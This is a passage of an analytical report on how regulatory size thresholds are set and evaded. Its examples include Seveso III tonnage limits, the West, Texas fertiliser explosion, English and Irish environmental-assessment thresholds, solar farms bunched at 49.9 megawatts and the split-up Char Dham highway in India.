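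The operator of every covered site must tell the public what the site does and which dangerous substances it holds. Operators of upper-tier sites must also write a safety report describing possible major accidents, how likely they are and how far the damage would reach. The report must cover floods, earthquakes and neighbouring sites that could set off an accident or make it worse. Public authorities normally prepare an emergency plan for the surrounding area. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), inspectors must visit upper-tier sites every year and lower-tier sites every three years, unless they set the schedule through a systematic appraisal of the dangers.

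With separate limits alone, a company could store a dozen poisonous chemicals, each just below its limit, and escape the directive. The summation rule prevents this. If no single substance reaches its limit, the operator divides the quantity of each substance (q) by its limit (Q) and adds the results. The site is covered if:

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + … ≥ 1

A site with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of ammonia holds 60% of the lower limit for chlorine and 50% of the lower limit for ammonia. The sum is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, which is above 1, so the site belongs to the lower tier. The operator then repeats the calculation with the higher limits and gets 6/25 + 25/200 = 0.24 + 0.125 = 0.365, which is below 1, so the upper-tier duties do not apply.

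The operator adds up each substance's fraction of its limit, separately for health, physical and environmental hazards, and the directive applies if any of the sums is 1 or more. Chlorine and ammonia are both poisonous to breathe, so both count towards the health sum. A site with 60% of the limit for a substance that is only toxic and 50% for one that is only explosive stays outside the directive, because its sums are 0.6 and 0.5. That is hard to defend if the explosion could burst the toxic tank. The rule for small stocks does take such chain reactions into account. An operator may leave out a substance at 2% of its limit or less, which is 0.2 tonnes for chlorine in the lower tier, but only if it is kept where it could not start a major accident elsewhere on the site.

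Tonnage does well on most of the five tests. Operators know it in advance and inspectors can check it. The usual way to avoid the threshold is to store less, which makes the site safer, although it may put more chemical lorries on the road. Some evidence suggests that tonnage also tracks danger. Governments reported 87 accidents and near misses for 2019 to 2022, and the European Commission found that most happened at upper-tier sites, which make up 43% of the 11,059 covered. But the directive defines a major accident as one at a site it covers, so these figures cannot show how many dangerous sites fall below the limits.

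### The explosion in West, Texas

On 17 April 2013, a fire at a fertiliser distributor in the town of West, Texas, set off an explosion that killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public and injured more than 260 people. *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016), by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, estimates that the building held 40 to 60 US tons of ammonium nitrate fertiliser, of which about 30 exploded. Another 100 tons were in a railway wagon, and tanks nearby held 17 tons of ammonia.

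The company was already above a federal threshold, but for ammonia rather than ammonium nitrate. Under the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) Risk Management Program, a site that holds more than a set quantity of a listed substance must review its hazards and plan for accidents. The threshold for ammonia was 10,000 pounds (5 US tons), and the company had more than three times that. Ammonium nitrate was not on the list, so no quantity of it would have triggered the rule. The company's 2011 plan named toxic releases, equipment failure and earthquakes as major hazards but left out fire and explosion. CSB investigators found that its study of effects beyond the fence considered only an ammonia leak. The threshold determined both whether the company had to do a study and which chemical it studied.

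The EPA had considered ammonium nitrate when it drew up the list in the early 1990s. Congress had told it to weigh how severely a release would hurt people, how likely a release was, and how many people it might reach. The agency put off listing unstable and reactive substances because it lacked a technically sound way to estimate their effects off site. The CSB later judged that ammonium nitrate met all three criteria. Explosions at Oppau in Germany in 1921 and Texas City in 1947 had each killed more than 500 people.

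Listing ammonium nitrate would not have been enough without a suitable limit. Seveso III lists it, with limits that depend on the grade. For ordinary ammonium nitrate fertiliser that meets European specifications, the lower tier starts at 1,250 tonnes. The stock in West, including the railway wagon, was at most about 145 tonnes, or 12% of that limit. Even with the ammonia added, the sum would have been below one half. If the fertiliser had failed the specifications, the limits would have been 10 tonnes for the lower tier and 50 for the upper, and the site would have been in the upper tier.

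Exposure had also grown since the company opened in 1962, because the town built closer to the property. A measure of tonnage would not have reflected this change. A 1972 photograph shows the nearest house about 265 feet (80 metres) from the property, but by 2013 there was a school little more than 200 feet away. The explosion happened at about 7:51 p.m. and could have injured many more people during school hours.

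Western Australia combines quantity with distance. The CSB reports that a store of more than 10 tonnes of ammonium nitrate must be at least 240 metres from homes and 300 metres from critical infrastructure. Otherwise, the government can limit the quantity or impose other safety conditions. In West, a block of flats stood about 140 metres from the centre of the blast and a nursing home about 190 metres away, so this rule would have covered the danger that the European tonnage limit did not.

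Correcting a list can take years. The investigators recommended in January 2016 that the EPA add the fertiliser, but the agency left it out of its 2017 amendments. The CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2019) records the response as unacceptable. The board reopened the recommendation in 2023, almost ten years after the explosion, after the EPA said it intended to evaluate a listing, according to the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2023). In February 2026 the EPA proposed to reduce the programme's burden on companies, according to its *Risk Management Program (RMP) Rule* page.

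### Whether assessments catch disaster risk

A good measure brings dangerous projects into assessment, but this helps only if the assessment examines the danger. In 2009–2011, over 65% of the countries that reported on their progress under the Hyogo Framework, a United Nations plan for reducing disasters, said they used environmental assessment to deal with the disaster risks of development. Hapuarachchi looked for evidence of this by comparing Sri Lanka and New Zealand, which differ widely in quality of governance. The study used interviews with officials and experts, focus groups, official documents and case studies of recent projects in each country.

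Neither country's system was effective against disaster risk, although New Zealand had better procedures and a better institutional setting. Hapuarachchi attributes the poor results mainly to environmental laws that did not explicitly mention disaster risk.

Landslide risks went largely unassessed in two Sri Lankan projects. The widening of a 105-kilometre highway through country already prone to landslides had no full environmental assessment because the official list covered new roads but not the widening of existing ones. A planner said that a small assessment took place where the road entered a wildlife area. A disaster expert complained of landslides and falling rock along the finished road. The Upper Kotmale hydropower project had a full assessment in 1994, but the assessment gave landslide hazards two lines and did not cover the places where displaced families would live. Work on their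 new housing began in September 2005, and by February 2006 nobody had started to map the landslide-prone areas. Residents later reported cracked houses and saturated ground.

Sri Lankan officials and experts disagreed about the remedy. A planner at the environmental authority argued that the law's phrase "adverse environmental effects" already covered any predictable disaster. A legal expert thought a broad term would cover more than a specific one. An assessment specialist replied that developers ignore whatever the law does not name. The two projects support the specialist's view, since the broad wording was in force throughout the resettlement.

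The study relies on a few projects and on people's judgements, and it does not estimate how many disasters assessment has prevented. It is better evidence that assessors neglect disaster risk than that assessment makes no difference. The Centre for a Smart Future (2026), a research group, found that the analysis of social impacts in Sri Lankan assessments was "chronically poor". Exposure and vulnerability depend on who lives near a project and how they live, so weak social analysis probably means weak risk analysis too. One remedy is to look for hazards earlier. For example, a Caribbean Development Bank guide makes a first hazard check part of screening.

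### The case for crude measures

A simple number can fail in many ways, but a general duty to deal with danger can also fail if regulators do not apply it. The United States already had such a duty when the fertiliser at West exploded. The Clean Air Act required anyone who stored an extremely hazardous substance, in any quantity, to identify the hazards and run a safe facility. A 1989 Senate report had said that these substances should include those that do harm by blast or fire. The EPA could have applied the duty to the fertiliser, but it did not do so before the explosion or cite the company under it afterwards.

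Because of the ammonia threshold, the company did have a hazard review, operating procedures, training and a step-by-step emergency plan for ammonia, and in 2006 the EPA cited it for filing its updated plan late. An inspector can prove a missed deadline or a stock of more than 10,000 pounds of ammonia much more easily than a failure to take reasonable care. Residents and courts can also check a number.

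A numerical threshold is quick and predictable to apply, so developers can check it before they buy land or borrow money. It also treats developers equally and leaves less room for bribes and political favours. However, a cost threshold treats the two $20 million schools the same, so it gives no extra protection to the children below the slope.

A crude measure can also be used to decide which cases need a closer assessment. Under New Zealand's dam-safety regulations of 2008, which Hapuarachchi describes, a dam's dimensions determined whether it counted as large. The owner of a large dam then had to classify it by the number of people at risk and the damage that a breach would do to homes, essential services and the environment. A dam in the medium or high class needed a safety programme with regular reviews and an emergency plan. The dimensions were easy to check, and only owners of large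 dams had to pay for the more difficult classification.

The classification measured the consequences of a dam failure but not its likelihood. The largest dam in the Waitohi irrigation and hydropower scheme would stand in an area of active faults, and the study found that a breach would be catastrophic. The regional council approved the scheme in 2013.

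## Setting the level and keeping it current

After choosing a measure, drafters have to set the threshold. Lowering it sends more of the harmless projects to assessment, and raising it exempts more of the dangerous ones. Both mistakes cost money, so drafters can compare them.

### Comparing the costs

The yearly cost of a threshold has two parts:

total cost = (assessments × cost of each) + (missed cases × avoidable loss from each)

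The avoidable loss is the harm an assessment would have prevented. If a flood would do $10 million of damage to a housing estate, but only $4 million with the drains an assessor would have recommended, the avoidable loss is $6 million.

Suppose developers in one country propose 1,000 projects a year, of which 50 are dangerous. Under a low threshold, officials assess 400 projects, including 45 of the dangerous ones, and miss 5. Under a high threshold, they assess 100 projects, including 30 dangerous ones, and miss 20. Each assessment costs $0.2 million. If L is the avoidable loss from a missed case in millions of dollars, the totals are:

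low threshold: 400 × 0.2 + 5L = 80 + 5L

high threshold: 100 × 0.2 + 20L = 20 + 20L

The low threshold costs $60 million more in assessments but misses 15 fewer dangerous projects, so it is cheaper overall if a missed case costs more than $4 million on average. If a missed case costs $10 million, the low threshold saves the country $90 million a year. A minister might still want to raise the threshold on hearing that 355 of the 400 assessments concerned harmless projects.

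Here it takes 300 ÷ 15 = 20 extra assessments to find one additional dangerous project, so the break-even loss is 20 times the cost of an assessment. In 2017 the UK government put that cost at £50,000, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee, which checks official estimates of what regulations cost. The Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities' *Post Implementation Review* (2023) cites research from 2020 that put it at £150,000 to £250,000 for a development of 500 homes. The break-even loss would be £1 million with the 2017 figure and £3 million to £5 million with the 2020 range. The 2020 research also found that the assessment took 8 to 18 months, and a full calculation would include what that delay costs the developer.

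A weaker measure also raises the break-even. If officials found only 35 dangerous projects under the low threshold instead of 45, they would need 60 extra assessments to find each additional dangerous project, and the break-even would rise to $12 million. If assessments prevent only half the harm from the dangerous projects they cover, a missed case has to do $8 million of harm before the avoidable loss reaches $4 million.

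Drafters who compare only two thresholds can overlook a better one between them. Suppose that under a middle threshold officials would assess 200 projects and find 40 of the dangerous ones. The table shows the yearly cost of each option in millions of dollars, assuming that officials would find every dangerous project if they assessed all projects.

| Option | Assessed | Missed | L = 1 | L = 4 | L = 10 | L = 30 |
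|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assessments | 0 | 50 | 50 | 200 | 500 | 1,500 |
| High threshold | 100 | 20 | 40 | 100 | 220 | 620 |
| Middle threshold | 200 | 10 | 50 | 80 | 140 | 340 |
| Low threshold | 400 | 5 | 85 | 100 | 130 | 230 |
| Assess everything | 1,000 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

If each missed dangerous project causes a $4 million loss, the high and low thresholds have the same total cost, and the middle one costs $20 million less. Each step down the table costs more per additional dangerous project found: $2 million from the high threshold to the middle one, $8 million from the middle to the low, and $24 million from the low to assessing everything. Drafters should keep lowering the threshold until the next step would cost more than the loss it prevents. The average result across all assessed projects can mislead them, because lowering the threshold adds only the projects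 just below it.

Making the first check cheaper changes the result more than any of these adjustments. Suppose officials screen all 400 projects above the low threshold at $10,000 each and send 90 of them to full assessment, including 42 of the dangerous ones. Screening costs $4 million and the assessments cost $18 million, which together is $2 million more than the high threshold costs without screening. Officials miss 8 dangerous projects instead of 20, so the low threshold is worthwhile if a missed case costs more than about $170,000. A threshold that triggers screening can therefore be much lower than one that triggers a full assessment.

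### When a missed case could be a catastrophe

The average loss is hard to estimate when a few missed cases could be disastrous. Suppose most missed cases cost $1 million, but one in a thousand is a dam failure or an explosion that costs $1 billion. The average is then about $2 million, and the high threshold is cheaper. If one in a hundred is a catastrophe, the average is about $11 million, and the low threshold is cheaper. The two thresholds cost the same when about one in 333 missed cases is a catastrophe.

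It would take a long time to settle the question from accident records. Under the high threshold, 20 dangerous projects a year go ahead without an assessment. If one in 333 of them caused a catastrophe, there would be one about every 17 years. The country would have a 55% chance of avoiding one in any given decade, and its officials might take that as evidence that the threshold was safe. The size of the worst loss may be just as uncertain. If it is $10 billion instead of $1 billion, the switch comes at about one in 3,300.

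When nobody can defend an estimate of the loss, officials can treat the extra $60 million a year that the low threshold costs as an insurance premium. The low threshold cuts the number of dangerous projects that nobody has examined from 20 a year to 5. Whether that reduction is worth the money is partly a political choice.

This argument needs a limit, because people can imagine a billion-dollar disaster resulting from almost any project, even a car park. It is persuasive only if there is an explanation of how the projects in question could cause a catastrophe and how an assessment would help prevent it. If the assessors would not recognise the danger, an assessment would not reduce the expected loss, however large the disaster.

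### Kaplow on exemptions

The discussion so far has treated project sizes as fixed, but developers may change their plans to avoid an assessment. *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (Kaplow, 2017) allows for this kind of response in a mathematical analysis of rules that exempt small firms.

The usual case for an exemption is that part of the cost of obeying a rule is fixed. In Kaplow's model, a regulated firm pays a fixed sum K, plus an extra amount k for each unit it produces, and the harm from each unit falls from h_N to h_R. If the firm's output q stayed the same, regulating it would be worthwhile when:

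(h_N − h_R − k) × q > K

Suppose the fixed cost is $200,000, the extra cost is $10 a tonne, and the rule reduces the harm from $80 a tonne to $30. The rule is then worthwhile for plants that make more than 5,000 tonnes. A plant that makes 1,000 tonnes would spend $210,000 to prevent $50,000 of harm, so exempting it saves society $160,000.

Firms sometimes change their output to avoid a rule, though. When a rule exempts output up to a certain limit, the most efficient firms in the model stay above the limit and obey the rule, the least efficient are below it anyway, and those in between produce exactly the limit. Similarly, firms in France face many more regulations once they have 50 employees, and Gourio and Roys (2012), in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, found many firms with exactly 49.

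This shrinking can hurt or help society, depending on how much harm the plant does before and after. Take a regulated plant that makes 8,000 tonnes and would earn the same profit if it shrank to the 5,000-tonne limit. Its lost sales would equal its savings in costs, including the cost of obeying the rule, so the only difference for society is the harm. That harm would rise from $240,000 at 8,000 regulated tonnes to $400,000 at 5,000 unregulated tonnes. If the limit were 2,000 tonnes, a plant that shrank to it from 8,000 would do only $160,000 of harm, and society would gain. Firms' incentive to shrink can therefore be too weak as well as too strong.

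Kaplow also shows that a costly rule does not always justify a large exemption. In the simple formula above, doubling the fixed cost doubles the exemption to 10,000 tonnes. But a firm that is undecided about shrinking to qualify for the exemption has already counted that cost in its decision, and raising the limit also lets firms that stay at the limit produce more unregulated output. In some cases it is best to have no exemption, however much the rule costs. Small plants can also do a large share of the damage. Kaplow cites US evidence that production moved to new small plants, which inspectors rarely visited, and that air quality suffered.

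The model does not fit dams and housing estates well, because it assumes that a firm's harm grows in proportion to its output, and a dam half the size may still flood the same village. But the analysis does reveal a gap in the error-cost calculation, which counts missed cases using developers' original designs and so omits projects that they shrink to avoid assessment. If a government raises a housing threshold from 100 homes to 150, it exempts the schemes of 120 homes that it intended to exempt, but also some schemes of 200 homes that developers cut to 150.

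### England's 2015 increase

England raised the thresholds for several kinds of development in 2015. Its thresholds determine only which projects need screening. Projects in sensitive areas, such as national parks, need screening whatever their size.

Before the change, urban development and industrial estates needed screening if they covered more than half a hectare. The change raised the threshold to 5 hectares for industrial estates and 1 hectare for urban development without housing. Under the new rules, a housing scheme needed screening if it covered more than 5 hectares, had more than 150 homes, or included more than 1 hectare of other urban development.

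The UK government's *Technical consultation on planning*, which opened in July 2014, supported the increase with figures from cases that had reached the Secretary of State. Of 160 urban projects between 2011 and 2014, only 20% needed an assessment. Of the 97 that were purely residential, 17 needed one. Fifteen of those 17 were in sensitive areas and the other two were larger than 5 hectares, so the proposed threshold would not have missed any of them. The government expected housing screenings to fall from about 1,600 a year to 300.

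This evidence is weaker than it looks because the cases were not a fair sample of all screenings. They reached the Secretary of State because somebody asked for a ruling, most often a developer whose local council had demanded an assessment. Even a random sample of 97 would have been too small. If 3% of small housing schemes were harmful, it would include no harmful schemes about one time in twenty. At that rate, about 40 of the 1,300 schemes a year that no longer needed screening would be harmful.

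The government also blamed the needless assessments partly on fear of lawsuits, which led some councils to demand assessments the law did not require and some developers to volunteer them. Raising the threshold helps with this problem only for projects below the new level.

In the consultation, 69% of respondents agreed that the old thresholds were unnecessarily low. The most useful objection was to measuring housing projects by area alone. The government had assumed 30 homes per hectare, or 150 homes on 5 hectares, but a tower block can fit several hundred flats on one hectare. Officials added the limit of 150 homes for this reason, according to the Department for Communities and Local Government's *Government response to the technical consultation on environmental impact assessment thresholds* (2015). They rejected a buffer zone around sensitive areas. They told those worried about several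 developments in one place that six schemes just below 150 homes would still total less than 1,000, the number at which serious effects were likely according to official guidance. The Secretary of State also kept the power to order screening of any project below the threshold.

The Department for Communities and Local Government's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Town and Country Planning (Environmental Impact Assessment) (Amendment)* (2015) estimated that the change would almost halve the number of screening decisions across all types of project. The number of harmful projects that went unexamined as a result is harder to estimate, because a project below the threshold normally leaves no screening record. By raising the threshold, the government also stopped collecting much of the information that would show whether the new threshold was too high.

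The industrial threshold later returned to half a hectare, until a 2018 amendment restored it to 5 hectares, according to *The EIA Regulations*, an article by the planning consultancy Nicholas Pearson Associates. Size may soon matter less. In a 2023 consultation, 51% of respondents thought that closeness to a sensitive area, or a likely route for harm to reach it, could be a better starting point than simple size thresholds, and 36% disagreed, according to the UK government's *Environmental Outcomes Reports* response of March 2026. Some opponents pointed out that the right distance varies with the place and the type of development. Ministers plan to replace the whole system by the end of 2027, according to a roadmap in the government's *Environmental Outcomes Reports* series.

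### Learning from past cases in Ireland

Ireland has considered a similar change and collected much more evidence for it. Irish law requires an assessment for developments of more than 500 homes and screening for any smaller development, even a single house. *Environment Impact Assessment Traffic Lights Study* (McCormack, 2022) used software to search thousands of planning files for the number of homes and any assessment report, and recommended that developments below 250 homes need no screening.

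In 3,065 cases from six local authorities, only 27 developments with fewer than 250 homes had an assessment report (0.9% of the total). Most of those cases were small, with at most 14 in each 25-home band from 150 homes upwards, so the 0.9% is weak evidence about developments just below the proposed threshold. A second set of 1,292 larger developments, which had gone to the national planning board, is more useful. In that set, 11% of developments with 225 to 249 homes had a report, about 12 times the 0.9% in the first set. The 11% is the figure to compare with the cost of screening.

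Some developers submitted a report as a precaution, so a report in the file does not prove that a development was dangerous. A missing report does not prove that a development was safe either. McCormack recommended that planning authorities keep the power to demand an assessment for developments of fewer than 250 homes. In the Department of Housing, Local Government and Heritage's *Public Consultation Environmental Impact Assessments Screening Thresholds*, the Irish government asked the public whether to introduce such lower limits at all.

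### Japan's wind farms

Until 2021, Japan required an assessment for wind farms of 10 megawatts or more. The Japan Times (2018) reported that the environment ministry planned to raise this threshold to encourage renewable energy and save developers time and money. Conservation groups feared that more forest would be cleared and more endangered birds would hit the turbines. The national threshold for compulsory assessment is now 50 megawatts.

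A 40-megawatt wind farm on a forested ridge needed a national assessment under the old threshold but falls below the new one. In Fukuoka it would still need a prefectural assessment, because the threshold there is 5 megawatts. The national change therefore shifted some of the assessment work to prefectures with such rules and removed the requirement elsewhere.

Turbines had also become more powerful. A 10-megawatt wind farm needs five 2-megawatt turbines but only two 5-megawatt ones, so a fixed capacity threshold applies to smaller groups of turbines as their capacity increases. This is a reason to raise the threshold from time to time, though hardly fivefold, and larger turbines create their own problems for birds and views.

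The ministry also had to consider how a high threshold affects developers' plans. The Renewable Energy Institute (2019), a Japanese research group, reported that companies had built many coal-fired power stations just below the size that required an assessment.

### Inflation and the American $100 million test

If inflation averages r a year, a money threshold of M is worth this much after t years, in the money of the first year:

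real value = M ÷ (1 + r)^t

At 2.5% annual inflation, a fixed $100 million threshold is worth only about $48 million in starting-year dollars after 30 years. A project that cost $50 million at the start would then cost about $105 million and cross the threshold without being any bigger.

In the United States, a 1993 executive order requires federal agencies to estimate the costs and benefits of a planned regulation, and compare it with alternatives, if its annual effect on the economy would be $100 million or more. The effect can be a cost or a saving, so a rule that removes regulation can also meet the threshold. US consumer prices roughly doubled over the next 30 years, so by 2023 a rule about half as large in real terms could meet it.

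In April 2023, President Biden raised the threshold to $200 million, roughly restoring its real value from 1993, according to Ballotpedia's *Executive Order 14094*. His order also required the threshold to be adjusted every three years in line with the size of the economy. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the first adjustment was due, and the threshold returned to $100 million. A month later, another order extended the review to most independent agencies, according to Ballotpedia's *Significant rule*.

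The effect of halving the threshold on the number of rules covered is hard to measure. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Economically significant rules*, a count by a think tank that campaigns against regulation, found 243 planned rules at the restored $100 million level, 9% more than the 222 at $200 million in Biden's final year. But the two governments were planning different rules, and many of Trump's were deregulatory. A fair test would apply both thresholds to the same list of rules.

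Inflation is no reason to let a threshold fall in real terms. If all prices double, the cost of an assessment and the damage from a missed case both double, so the best threshold stays the same in real terms. Politicians may have good reasons to want more or less analysis, but they should change the threshold openly rather than let its real value drift with inflation.

### Indexing, scheduled reviews and expiry dates

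Governments often change a threshold only after strong complaints, as the Philippines did when a backlog of projects built up. The law can instead provide for updates by linking the threshold to an index, requiring a review or setting an expiry date.

Indexing raises the threshold in line with a published measure of prices. Increases need no new decision, so nobody has to find parliamentary time or lobby for them. The drafters have to pick a suitable index. If construction costs rise by 5% a year and consumer prices by 2%, a construction threshold tied to consumer prices loses about a quarter of its value relative to construction costs in ten years. Adjusting the threshold every few years and rounding the result is better than changing it yearly, which would leave developers with awkward, shifting numbers.

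An index corrects only for prices, not for larger turbines, taller buildings or new evidence about harm. A price index also would not help with AI, where the compute needed to reach a given ability keeps falling.

A scheduled review can deal with all of these, if the reviewers look at them. *The Town and Country Planning (Environmental Impact Assessment) Regulations 2017*, the UK government's current rules for England, require a published review at least every five years. The first was due before 16 May 2022 and appeared ten months late, in March 2023. The Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities used it to describe the cost and length of assessments and to recommend a new system. The review contains no estimate of how many harmful projects had fallen below the 2015 thresholds or how many needless screenings the increase had prevented.

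A law can avoid this by naming the questions and requiring officials to collect the data from the start. The most important figure is the share of projects below the threshold that are dangerous, which officials can estimate only by examining some of those projects. In the worked example, 20 of the 900 projects below the high threshold are dangerous, or about 2%. A random sample of 50 would contain none of them about a third of the time, whereas a sample of 300 would contain six or seven on average. Full assessments of 300 projects would cost $60 million, as much as adopting the low threshold, but screening them at $10,000 each would cost $3 million. Officials could also spread the sample over several years.

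An expiry date puts more pressure on legislators, because the threshold lapses unless they renew it. The most important part of the rule is then what happens if they do nothing. If the duty to assess lapses along with the threshold, developers who oppose the duty can escape it by delaying the vote. They have a reason to want a prompt decision if the duty stays in force and officials must screen every project until a new threshold is set. Even so, a deadline creates uncertainty for anyone planning a project that will take years, and some developers will hurry or delay their applications to get the rule they prefer.

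These methods work best together. Indexing can adjust a cost threshold for inflation between reviews, and a review every five years can account for changes in technology and evidence. An expiry date makes more sense for a new kind of threshold, whose first level is largely a guess. None of these methods prevents a later government from changing the number. The United States, for example, abandoned its new adjustment rule after 21 months.

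## Stopping projects from being split or trimmed to stay under the line

Developers can avoid even a well-chosen threshold by trimming or splitting their projects. Suppose a country requires an assessment for housing schemes of 150 homes or more. A developer who wants to build 160 homes can trim the scheme to 149. One who wants to build 240 can split the scheme into two applications for 120 homes each.

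Trimming a project makes it smaller and sometimes safer, although building 149 homes below an unstable slope is hardly safer than building 160. Splitting a 240-home project in half still allows all 240 homes to be built and hides their combined effect. If a stream can carry the extra rainwater from 180 homes, neither half alone would flood the village downstream, but the two together would.

Developers also divide projects for ordinary reasons. Banks lend in stages, land comes up for sale in pieces, and few contractors can take on a whole motorway. A regulator can rarely prove that a developer meant to avoid an assessment, so a rule that depends on intent will seldom apply.

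### How bunching is measured

Trimming leaves a trace in planning records, because too many projects end up just below the threshold and too few just above it. To measure this bunching, economists sort projects into narrow size bands and count them. They leave out the bands near the threshold, fit a smooth curve to the others, and use the curve to predict how many projects the missing bands would hold if the threshold had no effect. An invented example with a threshold of 150 homes might look like this:

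| Homes in the scheme | Predicted schemes | Actual schemes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130–139 | 44 | 44 | 0 |
| 140–149 | 40 | 85 | +45 |
| 150–159 | 36 | 8 | −28 |
| 160–169 | 32 | 15 | −17 |
| 170–179 | 28 | 28 | 0 |

There are 45 more schemes than predicted just below the threshold and 45 fewer just above it, which suggests that developers trimmed about 45 schemes. The excess is about 1.1 times the predicted number of 40.

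Splitting produces a different pattern from trimming. If ten developers each divide a 290-home scheme into two of 145, the 140–149 band gains 20 schemes, but the ten missing schemes are near 290, so there is no gap just above 150. An excess just below 150 without a matching gap above it is therefore a reason to look for neighbouring applications with the same owner and similar dates.

Much of the evidence comes from public procurement, where officials can often avoid a full competition for small contracts. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied a Czech reform that let public bodies choose which firms could bid for contracts below new thresholds. Contracts bunched just below those thresholds in construction and services, and less so in goods. Among the manipulated contracts, the winner was three times as likely to be an anonymous company, which could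 hide its owners, so some officials seem to have avoided competition because they had something to hide.

The Czech result doesn't show that the projects developers trim to avoid environmental assessment are more dangerous than average. An assessment can take a year or more, so even an honest developer with a harmless project has reason to trim it.

The same method can show which public bodies are responsible. In Italian data, the Forum for Research on Eastern Europe and Emerging Economies (2015) found much more bunching in the contracts of a large national state-owned company than in those of local or smaller central administrations. *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement* (Ivars and Olave Cruz, 2025) distinguished the two kinds of avoidance in Colombia and found that officials reduced the value of some contracts and divided others.

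Bunching can also have innocent causes. People like round numbers, equipment comes in standard sizes, and another law may use the same threshold. Analysts can check for these causes by looking for the same bunching in the years before the rule began, or in a region without it. The Czech thresholds were useful for research because they were new.

### Solar farms at 49.9 megawatts

The bunching of English solar farms just below 50 megawatts is easy to see without a fitted curve. Until the end of 2025, farms above that size had to go through the national planning process for major infrastructure, while smaller ones could get permission from the local council. The threshold determined the planning route, not whether a project needed an environmental assessment. But the national route was more complex and expensive, according to pv magazine's *UK planning reform targets solar development dead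 zone* (2024), so developers had a similar reason to stay below the threshold.

Solar Energy UK, the industry's trade body, counted 174 solar farms in England, built or planned, at 49.9 megawatts and none between 50 and 99.9. IPE Real Assets looked at 1,844 ground-mounted projects that had won permission or were awaiting a decision between 2010 and 2024. Only 12 exceeded 50 megawatts, and the smallest of those was 138.

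The gap is this wide because most of the extra cost of the national process comes with the first megawatt over the threshold. If the national process costs £2 million more than the local one, a developer who builds 60 megawatts instead of 49.9 pays about £200,000 in added process costs for each extra megawatt. At 392 megawatts, the average size of the 12 large projects, that falls to less than £6,000. Developers therefore had reason either to stay at 49.9 megawatts or to build something much larger, and some who would otherwise have built 70-megawatt farms may have built bigger ones instead of smaller ones.

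The government first proposed to raise the threshold to 150 megawatts but settled on 100 after a consultation. The change took effect on 31 December 2025 (*Solar NSIP threshold raised to 100MW*, by the law firm Mills & Reeve, 2026). The main official reason was that solar technology had advanced since the old threshold was set in 2008, so a 50-megawatt farm no longer justified the national process.

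That is a good reason to raise a threshold that has become too low, but raising it doesn't stop trimming. Farms of 60 to 90 megawatts now make sense, but a developer with room for 110 has a reason to stop at 99.9. To weaken that incentive, the government would have to reduce the jump in cost at the threshold, for instance with a lighter version of the national process for farms slightly above it.

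### The Char Dham highway

A bunching test can miss splitting if the parts are small. In India, the road ministry treated about 825 kilometres of mountain highway as 53 projects. The projects averaged 16 kilometres, far below the 100-kilometre threshold for environmental assessment, so they would not have stood out in a count of roads just under 100 kilometres.

The Char Dham project, announced in December 2016, widens the roads to four Hindu shrines in the Himalayan state of Uttarakhand and a fifth route towards the Chinese border. The government first described it as about 900 kilometres long. According to the Supreme Court of India's *Citizens for Green Doon & Ors. Versus Union of India & Ors* (2021), the plans included 16 bypasses, realignments and tunnels, 15 flyovers, 101 small bridges and 3,516 culverts. Five of the seven stretches of highway that the court listed were longer than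 100 kilometres, so the project would have crossed the length threshold whether the ministry had counted it by stretch or as a whole.

Opponents went to the National Green Tribunal, India's environmental court, in February 2018. They argued that the ministry had divided the road to avoid an assessment, and that cutting the hillsides and dumping the spoil would cause landslides. The Wire's *Char Dham highway case SC overrules NGT* reports that the judges had finished 14 hearings when a new chairperson decided to start again, and the Supreme Court ordered the original bench to finish. In September 2018 the tribunal ruled that each section was a separate project shorter than 100 kilometres, so none needed an assessment. It still set up a committee to oversee the work because the mountains were fragile.

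In August 2019 the Supreme Court replaced this with a stronger committee under Ravi Chopra, an environmental scientist. It told the committee to examine the project's effects on the Himalayan valleys as a whole, to have the ministry carry out a full or rapid impact assessment, and to consider whether the project should be revised. About two and a half years after the project was announced, the court had in effect ordered the study that the 100-kilometre rule had not required.

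The committee reported in July 2020, and its members disagreed only about the width of the road. They had found long stretches of steep, freshly cut slope with no protection or drainage. The project had 435 sites for dumping excavated rock and soil. In a third of the 53 sections, the expected spoil exceeded the sites' capacity, a shortage planners could have found before digging began by comparing the two figures.

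On width, 13 members wanted two lanes with paved shoulders, 12 metres across including the earth verges. Five members, including Chopra, wanted a carriageway of 5.5 metres, the ministry's own standard since 2018 for mountain roads with moderate traffic. The Supreme Court sided with the five in September 2020. By then, contractors had cut the hillside for the wider road along 537 (81%) of the 662 officially approved kilometres.

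The defence ministry then asked the court to allow the wider road on three routes to the border so that military vehicles could pass one another. The court agreed in December 2021, saying that it could not second-guess the needs of the armed forces. But it found that the project was "riddled with environmental issues" and allowed the widening only if the ministries carried out the committee's unanimous recommendations. A new oversight committee, led by a retired judge, was to check that they did. The court did not order an assessment of the 53 sections as one project under the ordinary rules.

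### The government's justification

The Ministry of Road Transport and Highways defended the division in a written answer to parliament, *Char Dham Maha Marg Vikas Pariyojana* (2023). The minister said that each of the 53 projects was independent, with its own start and end points at important places along the highways, and that none needed an assessment. He also said that the project makes travel faster and safer and that the government was following the expert committee's directions.

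Two details support the government's position, at least in part. Nine sections would have kept each one below 100 kilometres, so the number 53 probably reflects how the ministry awarded its contracts as well as any wish to avoid assessment. Also, according to the minister's answer, widening a national highway needs clearance only if it is longer than 100 kilometres and takes more than 40 metres of additional land on existing routes, or 60 metres on bypasses and realignments. A highway official told the Indian news site Scroll that the authorities usually sought a strip 24 metres wide. If that was true along most of the route, even a single 825-kilometre project might have been exempt. The tribunal relied on length, so nobody tested this argument.

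Critics reject the whole defence. The Quint's *Char Dham Project* describes the division as a way for the government to bypass environmental clearance. By contrast, Deshpande (2026), in *Cause and Effect of Environment Litigation*, calls opponents' lawsuits a form of "lawfare" that serves fringe interests and political activism. The records show that the ministry divided the road and that the sections therefore escaped assessment, but not why it chose those sections.

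### The landslide record

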